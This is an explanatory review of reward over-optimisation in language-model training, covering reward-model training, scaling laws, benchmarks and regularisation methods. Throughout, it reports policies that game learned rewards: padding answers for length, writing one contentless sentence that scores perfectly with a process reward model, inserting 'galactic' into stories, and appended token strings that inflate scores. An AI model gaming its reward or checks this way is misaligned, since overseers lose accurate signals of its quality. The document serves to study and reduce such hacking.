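# Training reward models that generalise, as a way to reduce reward over-optimisation

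## How optimising a learned reward goes wrong

Developers want to train language models to give responses that people judge to be good, but people cannot judge every response a model produces during training. Developers therefore fit a second model, the reward model, to a limited collection of human judgements, and train the language model to raise the reward model's score. The responses improve at first, but past some point they get worse even as the score keeps rising, a failure called reward over-optimisation.

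The policy is the language model being trained. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which stands in for true quality, and the gold reward is the standard of true quality. Over-optimisation is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. The related term reward hacking covers any behaviour that gains a policy proxy reward through an error in the reward, without producing the intended quality.

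### From human judgements to a score

Most work on the problem starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Contractors first wrote demonstration answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine sampled responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into preference pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, so nine ranked responses gave 36 pairs, and fitted the reward model to these pairs. Finally, they trained the policy on 31,000 unlabelled prompts, using the reward model's score in place of a human judgement.

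Most reward models are themselves language models, with a small output layer that yields a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to human choices. It puts the probability that people prefer the response y⁺ to the response y⁻ at

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

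Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means making this loss small on average over the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the two responses score the same, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. The loss is also computed only on responses in the data set, so it does not directly constrain the score of a response unlike any of them. That score depends on what the model happened to learn from the pairs it was trained on.

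Reward models predict human preferences imperfectly even on familiar kinds of responses. The contractors who compared responses for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of these contractors with 72.4% accuracy when their labels were in the training data, and 69.6% when they were not.

### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, and a larger n means stronger optimisation.

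Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters instead. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains a second network, the value function, to predict reward, and makes sampled responses that score above the prediction more probable. Clipping removes the incentive to move far from the recent policy in any one update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards with each other, so it needs no value function. In the version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

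With either algorithm, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the model from which policy training starts. The policy π then maximises

average r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference model and τ sets the weight of the penalty. (Most papers write β for this weight, but β has another use below.) The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically. A policy that always gave one particular response, to which the reference model assigned a probability of 1 in 200, would stand at log 200, or 5.3 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ouyang and colleagues added this KL penalty specifically to reduce over-optimisation.

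Best-of-n involves no penalty, but it too moves the distribution of responses, and the distance has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, so sampling sixty times as much adds only about four nats of drift.

### The gold and proxy experiment

Finding where true quality starts to fall requires measuring it at many points during optimisation, and that many human labels would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as chosen. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy with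 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so nothing explicitly kept the policy close to its starting point.

The proxy score went up throughout. Gold reward rose and then fell, along a curve that depended on the method of optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted best were

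best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α governs the early gain and β how quickly the gain wears off. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and has lost its whole gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and has lost its whole gain at e times that distance, about 2.7 times, so its decline is more gradual. (The second formula breaks down near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still held, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

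Larger reward models did better. With the number of comparisons fixed, both coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, β shrank as the reward model grew while α could stay the same, so a larger reward model postponed the decline without changing the early gain much.

More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data made almost no difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 (chance is 0.693). The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. The gold reward of a 6-billion-parameter policy started higher and rose less than that of the smaller one, but it peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

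Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same effect. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already reported a similar result with human judges, who rated PPO and best-of-n about equally at the same average reward, although the PPO policy had drifted further. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods, though it works well within a single method.

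These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for individual prompts are much messier. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using the smaller policy and a proxy with 12 million parameters. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. That last score looks like a mistake by the gold model, but the experiment treats gold scores as the truth, so it can't detect any gap between them and what people actually want.

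*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic, so over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model.

The other extension, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), gives a rule for how the amount of data affects gold reward, which the 2022 experiment lacked. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, it found the n, up to 8,192, at which gold reward peaked. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the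 variation, against 80.3% for the square root of the number and 57.1% for the number itself. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so it is less certain that the growth follows this exact form than that it is slow. If the peak were strictly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would raise it by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a bound in a simplified setting, where the gain in gold reward can be at most

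σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

In this formula, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of gold rewards (not the function above), and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, further drift cannot raise that limit, and with an imperfect proxy it may lower the gold reward.

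The theorem does not, however, set a limit on what better reward models can do. It assumes that the gold rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison between two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise from one response to similar ones. Better training might improve how well they do this, and the measured curves come from ordinary training.

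### Five outputs, worked through

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example in which the policy has only five possible outputs. The proxy reward is nearly right for the three common outputs, a, b and c, but far too high for the two rare ones, d and e. After optimisation of strength λ, each output's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(λ × proxy reward). This is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective above, with λ = 1/τ.

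| Output | True reward | Proxy reward | Base probability | Probability at strength 6 | Probability at strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.300 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| d | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.035 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| e | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Average proxy reward | | | 0.300 | 0.785 | 0.923 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.3085 | 0.666 | 0.398 |

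Moderate optimisation takes probability away from a, which is worthless, and most of it goes to c, the best output. Average true reward therefore rises from 0.3085 to a peak of about 0.67 near strength 6.

After that, a has almost no probability left to lose, and further changes come mainly from the score differences among the top-scoring outputs. Output d scores 0.12 above c, so its probability relative to c grows by a factor of exp(0.12λ), which is about 2 at strength 6 and 11 at strength 20. Output c starts with 4.6 times the probability of d and stays more probable until a strength of about 12.7. By strength 20, the three best-scoring outputs hold nearly all the probability, in an order that has little to do with their true reward. Average true reward has fallen to 0.398, although the average proxy reward has risen throughout.

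Best-of-n goes through the same stages. Average true reward peaks at 0.680 when n is 8, drops to 0.29 at n = 100 and approaches 0.10 as best-of-n selects e almost every time. The example also shows that the KL formula for best-of-n gives only an upper bound, as Wahi notes. At n = 4,096 the formula gives 7.3 nats, but a policy that always produces e has a KL divergence of only log 200, or 5.3 nats.

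### Why the score fails where optimisation leads

Ordinary noise accounts for part of the shortfall between proxy and gold reward. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent, normally distributed error, and gold rewards are also normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy scores then favours lucky errors as well as good responses. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)) points of gold reward, or half a point if the variances are equal. Because this fraction is positive, optimising harder never lowers the average gold reward in this model. Noise of this kind can therefore explain why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but not why it eventually falls.

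Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to distribution shift. The reward model learned from responses that the policy gave before optimisation, and optimisation makes the policy respond differently. The new responses are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the reward model's training data, and their scores are less closely linked to their quality. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will then keep lengthening the policy's answers well past the point where length helps. Length is then a spurious feature, one that correlates with preference in the data without making a response better.

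With Wahi's numbers, the proxy correctly ranks 94% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the base policy, because d and e hardly ever turn up. For pairs drawn from the policy at strength 20, the proxy gets practically every ranking wrong, because almost all the probability is now on c, d and e, which it ranks in reverse. The proxy itself has not changed, and it would have passed a test on ordinary responses.

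Errors in a proxy can also do harm close to the base policy. Wahi's second proxy puts its largest error on output a, which the base policy already gives half the time. Optimising against that proxy lowers true reward from the start, even though the policy gives hardly any unfamiliar outputs. An error's effect depends on whether optimisation leads the policy to the outputs where the error occurs. When an error that looked negligible in testing turns out to matter, the usual reason is distribution shift.

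Over-optimisation is easily confused with overfitting, but the two are different. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that an overfitted model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on. An over-optimised policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones.

### Where preference reward models remain in use

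Mathematics and code now mostly rely on rewards that a program can check, such as a correct final answer or a passed test. Preference reward models are used mainly where no such check exists. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives clinical counselling and creative writing as examples, and reports over-optimisation in both with a current model. Training on the reward model alone kept raising its score, while results on outside benchmarks fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for creative writing. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Developers also combine both kinds of reward. DeepSeek-R1 was trained mainly on checkable problems, but according to Lambert, the last stage of its recipe uses preference reward models for general requests.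 Reward models also have uses beyond policy training, including selecting training data and ranking finished outputs (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*).

### Two places to intervene

Over-optimisation requires both an error in the reward and a policy that moves towards that error, so developers can reduce it by addressing either. Reward-side methods change how developers build or train the reward model. Policy-side defences leave the reward as it is and change how the policy optimises it, for instance with a KL penalty, early stopping or a cap on n in best-of-n sampling.

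In the five-output example, the best policy-side choice is to stop near strength 6, where the true reward is about 0.67. Finding that point takes some knowledge of the true reward, because the proxy average doesn't show when the true reward starts to fall, and a KL penalty has its own limits. Correcting the scores of d and e to their true values would work better, because the proxy would then rank c first and unlimited optimisation would end at a true reward of 0.90. But d and e together make up only 4% of the base policy's outputs, so preference data from that policy would contain few examples of either. A reward-side method therefore has to score such responses correctly using evidence that is mostly about other responses.

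## What it means for a reward model to generalise, and how to measure it

A reward model generalises when its scores stay accurate on responses outside its training data. This definition doesn't specify which responses, and researchers use "generalise" for at least four properties, which do not always occur together.

Held-out accuracy is the share of preference pairs that a reward model ranks correctly when the pairs are new but come from the same source as its training data. The figures of about 70% from Ouyang and colleagues are held-out accuracies. Transfer accuracy is the share ranked correctly when the prompts and responses come from a different source, such as other users, tasks or language models. A reward model has wording stability if it ranks responses the same way after rewording that preserves their meaning. Accuracy under optimisation is a reward model's accuracy on responses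 from a policy that has been optimised against it.

Over-optimisation is a failure of accuracy under optimisation, the hardest of these properties to measure. It is hard to measure because the relevant responses do not exist until someone runs the optimisation, and different optimisers produce different responses.

### Several scoring rules can fit the same data

Suppose that each question in a data set has three facts worth stating, that every answer spends 40 words on each fact it gets right, and that people always prefer the answer with more facts. Consider reward models of the form

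r = a × (correct facts) + b × (words / 40), with a + b = 1.

In these data the number of facts always equals the number of words divided by 40. Every choice of a and b therefore gives the same scores, the same training loss and a held-out accuracy of 100%. The rules disagree only about answers of a kind that the data do not contain:

| Answer | Score if b = 0 | Score if b = 0.25 | Score if b = 1 |
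|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, 40 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two facts, 80 words | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three facts, 120 words | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One fact, 400 words | 1 | 3.25 | 10 |

With b = 0.25, a policy can score higher than the complete answer by stating one fact and padding it to 400 words. For any b above zero, the padded answer scores higher once it is longer than 40 × (1 + 2/b) words, which is 360 words for b = 0.25 and 1,640 words for b = 0.05. A smaller weight on length only increases how far optimisation has to go before it does harm.

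More data of the same kind would not help, because all the rules would fit it equally well. Tests of transfer accuracy and wording stability could also miss the problem. The reward model would make no errors on new questions if the answers still used 40 words per fact, and it would give paraphrases of the same length the same scores.

This failure is called reward misgeneralisation. The reward model fits its training pairs but scores new responses by a rule that nobody intended. Here the rule relies on length, a spurious feature. In real policies, the effect is called length hacking, and *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) lists it among the most common forms of reward hacking. Reward models can also rely on other spurious features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores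 to responses containing apologies.

In real preference data, unlike in the example, some short answers beat long ones, and training on those pairs lowers the weight on length. But if such pairs are rare, ignoring them barely reduces accuracy. If the shorter response wins in only 5% of pairs, a rule that always picks the longer one is right 95% of the time.

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that users tend to prefer long responses to concise ones, and that reward models learn this bias. Whether better training could remove the bias depends on why users prefer long responses. If they do so because long responses contain more, a better-trained reward model could learn to reward the content instead. If they prefer length itself, the fault is in the labels, and a reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would still reward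 padding.

### New prompts and new responses

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of transfer accuracy. It has 2,985 chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, so guessing scores 50%. The best reward models now exceed 95%.

High scores on RewardBench do not carry over well to other benchmarks. *Think Twice* (2025) compares the same models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes RM-Bench as testing sensitivity to subtle changes in content and bias towards style, and RMB as covering 49 real-world scenarios. The open reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8% on RewardBench, 67.3% on RM-Bench and 60.2% on RMB. InternLM2-7B-reward scores six points lower than Skywork on RewardBench but seven points higher on RMB, so the models' ranking also depends on the benchmark.

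*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users, whereas most earlier benchmarks reuse prompts from tests that developers also run on their policies. The reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. One subset instead has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strong preferences among the right ones.

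Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from having to score the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that independently won each comparison with probability 0.9 would beat all three only 73% of the time. The variation between subjects is more informative. The top model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1%, but it scores 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and only 66.3% at checking whether responses follow precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

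Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models. The two benchmarks agreed more closely on these models than on other developers' models, which may mean that some developers had tuned theirs to the older benchmark. On mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat others built on Llama models ten times the size. Transfer accuracy therefore depends on what the underlying language model can already do, as well as on the preference data.

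### Changes of wording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests wording stability by altering RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. The changes include paraphrasing text with a language model, adding typos, translating text into Spanish and back, and putting quotation marks around it. Most changes apply equally to both responses in a pair, so the better response should still score higher even if a change makes the style worse. Ten leading reward models, large and small, lost accuracy, and some fell below chance.

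One of the changes exposed a flaw in RewardBench. In every mathematics pair, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. That is still well above chance, but the drop shows that part of the original score came from recognising the format.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model in the standard way and measured it by category:

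| Category | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy after all changes | Points lost to paraphrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Chat, hard pairs | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Paraphrase is the change most like what a policy might do in ordinary use, and it lowers performance by 5 to 12 points. Outside the safety category, most of the loss comes from stranger changes, such as encoding the prompt by shifting each letter 13 places, so the overall drop probably overstates the effect of ordinary rewording. Wu and colleagues then train reward models to give paraphrases similar scores.

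### Responses written to fool a reward model

A reward model can also fail by ignoring a change that should matter. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark that tests for this failure, and a method for editing it out of a reward model. The benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a version containing one deliberate flaw. The flaws follow 13 patterns, including citing a false authority, leaving out a required reasoning step, removing proper caveats and answering a slightly different question.

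Two attorneys wrote or revised the good responses for 784 of the pairs, which cover law, policy and compliance. A language model then inserted the flaws, and law students checked the results. The flawed versions are on average 1.01 times as long as the good ones, so a preference for length can't explain the errors on these pairs. The other 419 are hard chat pairs from RewardBench.

Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Accuracy varied much more between patterns than between these averages. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was right on every pair for one pattern of broken reasoning, but on only 21% of the pairs in which the flawed response had lost its caveats. Larger models were not always more accurate, as a 20-billion-parameter model averaged 79.9% and a 3-billion-parameter model from another family averaged 82.8%.

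For optimisation, the 21% probably matters more than the average, because a policy can gain reward through whichever flaw the reward model misses. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites supporting evidence that pessimistic summaries of a reward model's performance predict policy results better than averages do. But a good score on RewardHackBench shows only that a reward model avoids 13 error patterns that people chose in advance, and an optimiser may find others.

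### Responses that training finds

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used an optimiser to search for weaknesses in process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. They studied these models in competition mathematics, where the reward can be checked independently against the correct answer.

The static tests gave mixed results. Rewording a solution changed the scores of two models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by no more than 0.04 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, so both were stable under rewording. Inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork model's by only 0.15.

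The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by GRPO on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, using only process reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%. With the Qwen model, reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen model gives low scores to wrong steps, and a solution's reward is the score of its worst step, so a sentence with no mathematics in it loses no points.

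Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 examination, without changing the mathematics, to see what the Skywork model had been rewarding. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but little of it can have come from correct solutions, because accuracy was close to zero.

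The rewording result also shows a limit of static tests, because scores that are stable under rewording on ordinary text may not be stable on the text that optimisation produces. Rewording hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions but removed much of the reward from optimised ones. The comparison is not exact, since the static test used the larger Skywork model.

Resistance to one optimiser also doesn't guarantee resistance to another. In a separate test on eight flawed solutions, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the reward when added to a solution. The search raised the smaller Skywork model's average reward from 0.237 to 0.954. It failed against the Qwen model, whose average reward fell from 0.658 to 0.437 with 100 tokens, even though reinforcement learning exploited that same model within 100 steps.

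The training experiment was a harsh test because such a small policy rarely solves these problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy might have gained some of its reward by solving problems correctly.

### Whether accuracy predicts the result of optimisation

The direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is expensive and noisy, and that the result may depend on the training algorithm, the amount of computation and other choices. A static test that predicted the result would save much of this work, so several groups have compared reward models' accuracy on fixed responses with the results of policy training.

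Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgement as the final measure. They computed 12 metrics in 12 domains, using 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses. They then trained policies with a range of reward models and collected crowdsourced human preferences between the resulting policies. Among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. This makes RewardBench a poor way to choose between similarly strong reward models, though it does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

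Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, they measured the increase in gold reward from optimising the proxy as a fraction of the increase from optimising the gold model directly. The correlation between this fraction and the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy therefore helped predict how well optimising a proxy would work, but proxies with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

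Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if the proxy's only errors were the independent, normally distributed noise that Gao and colleagues analysed, under which gold reward never falls. If s is the gold reward gained per point of proxy reward, then

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√s) / π.

Gold reward hardly fell for any proxy with one choice of gold model, but fell for nearly all of them with another, although the accuracies were similar. If the proxies' errors behaved like noise, an accuracy of 75% would mean a gain of 0.5 points of gold reward per proxy point, and 90% would mean 0.90. The damage must therefore have come from errors that do not behave like noise, which accuracy does not distinguish from harmless ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects more generally that ranking accuracy treats every departure from the true reward as harmful, although different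 errors affect the policy in different ways.

Which errors matter seems to depend on how far optimisation goes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the best predictor for best-of-n was accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones, while for PPO, which optimised harder, it was accuracy at telling very good responses from middling ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise argues that errors among high-reward responses affect policy training more, and that comparing average rewards misses them. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses calibration among the highest-scoring responses as a warning of reward hacking in best-of-n.

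Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kind of static test predicts best. They worked in mathematics, where correctness can serve as gold reward, with 14 reward models from different developers. For each one they sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem and fitted the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues to both the gold and the proxy reward. They then computed

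γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve).

A γ of zero means the proxy tracks gold reward exactly. Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of over-optimisation, but it includes any gap between the curves, even the ordinary shortfall before gold reward starts to fall. Measuring γ took more than 500,000 model runs per reward model.

They compared γ with the results of 16 static tests. The figures below are for one of their two policies, and r² is the share of the variation in γ that the test score accounts for.

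| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by a language model | One, from the same version of GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by a language model | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by a language model | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
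| Rewritten by a language model | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The top row is RewardBench's mathematics test. Its correct solutions are written by humans and average 219 tokens, while its wrong ones are machine-written and average 407, so a reward model can tell many of them apart without checking the mathematics. Making the correct solutions look machine-written helped only a little. Taking wrong solutions from many different models helped more, because it tests the reward model on more kinds of error. A test that restyled one wrong solution three times added little variety and predicted almost as badly as the original.

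These correlations may overstate how well the better tests predict γ, because Kim and colleagues drew the test pairs and the problems for γ from the same set of 500. The test that best predicted γ was not the best predictor of results after PPO. One test had an r² above 0.83 with PPO results, while another had an r² close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results. In code and safety, with nine reward models, Kim and colleagues' design still did better than RewardBench and RM-Bench, though the relationship in safety was weak.

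The two experiments' results on RewardBench seem to conflict, since it predicted fairly well for Wen and colleagues and hardly at all for Kim and colleagues. The choice of reward models probably explains much of the difference. Wen and colleagues used models that differed mainly in the amount of label noise, which lowers accuracy and policy quality together. Kim and colleagues used models from different developers, which had probably picked up different spurious features, so a test that allowed one particular shortcut could rank them in almost any order. In practice, developers choosing a reward model are comparing models that differ in this second way.

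More responses per prompt helped in both experiments, but by different amounts. When Wen and colleagues increased the number from two to five, the rank correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Taking the test responses from the initial policy brought no consistent improvement, and those responses still differ from the ones that optimisation will later produce.

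Accuracy also predicts results less well for PPO than for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and average result was 0.87. They then trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. When the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models, benchmark scores from about 50% to 68% led to similar policies. Policies did significantly worse when the reward model came from a different line, even with some of the top-scoring reward models. These runs provide little evidence about over-optimisation, because Malik and colleagues used a KL penalty and reported the best checkpoint of each run, before any later decline.

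Accuracy also falls short because it doesn't capture how quickly a policy learns from the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed how the policy's probabilities change during training in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* PPO and similar methods respond to how far a response's reward is from the average, whereas accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gives three responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 therefore has the same accuracy as one that gives them 0, 1 and 2, but it provides a far weaker signal.

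Razin and colleagues find that reward variance matters as well as accuracy. This variance is measured over the policy's own responses, so the same reward model can work well for training one policy and poorly for another. That is consistent with the mismatch between model lines that Malik and colleagues saw, though it may not be the cause. Low variance slows improvement, which is a different problem from a fall in gold reward.

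All four groups agree that a single accuracy figure on fixed pairs is not enough to predict how a policy will turn out. Wen et al. and Kim et al. also agree that the choice of test responses strongly affects how much accuracy can predict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that, in creative writing, the more accurate of two kinds of judge trained the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. A method that raises benchmark accuracy may therefore do little to reduce over-optimisation. Stronger evidence that a method reduces it comes from optimising a policy hard against the new reward model and measuring gold reward throughout.

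## Regularising the reward model's hidden states and scores

Some reward-side methods regularise the reward model. They keep the same preference pairs and either add a term to the training loss or alter the labels, to discourage solutions that fit those pairs but are likely to fail on other responses.

### How a new reward head disturbs a language model

Pretraining teaches a language model to turn any text into a list of numbers, the hidden state, from which the model's output layer, or head, predicts the next token. To make a reward model, developers normally replace this head with a reward head, whose weights start out random. In the simplest case the score is

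r(x, y) = w · h(x, y),

where h is the hidden state at the end of the response and w is the reward head's list of weights.

Training then adjusts w and the underlying language model together. The reward loss pushes the hidden states of chosen responses in the direction of w and those of rejected responses the opposite way. At the start, this direction is random and unrelated to quality, so training can lower the loss partly by changing the hidden states to fit an arbitrary w. The same parameter changes also alter the hidden states of texts unlike the training data, which the preference pairs don't constrain, so the model may lose features that would have helped it judge unfamiliar responses.

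Kumar and colleagues described this distortion in 2022, in theory and in several computer-vision tasks. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) looked for it in preference learning in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They compared training only the reward head with training the language model as well, using 8,000 preference pairs. Training both raised held-out accuracy from 62.2% to 66.1%, but lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from 68.8% to 65.1%. The two reward models did equally well on human judgements of answers to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, so only one of the two transfer tests shows a sign of distortion.

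However, freezing the language model is not a good remedy. With 40,000 pairs or more, the fully trained reward model did better on all three tests than the one with a frozen language model, because the pretrained hidden states alone do not carry enough information about preferences.

### Two heads on the same hidden states

Yang and colleagues instead keep the original language-model head and attach the reward head beside it, so that both use the same hidden states. They call the result the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). It minimises

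(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss.

The reward loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The text-generation loss measures how well the language-model head still predicts responses from the preference data, so it rises if preference training damages the hidden states that this head relies on. The weight α is 0.01 by default. Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs was lower both without the text-generation loss and with α set to 0.1.

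*Would I Lie To You?* (2024) uses a similar design for a different purpose. A single model both writes candidate responses and scores them, and the regularisation preserves its ability to write them while the reward head is trained.

### From an adversarial policy to a text-generation loss

Yang and colleagues derive the extra term by imagining a policy that tries to exploit the reward model during training. The reward model r should fit the preference pairs while leaving this adversary little to gain:

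minimise over r: reward loss + γ · max over π of J(r, π),

where J(r, π) = average r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

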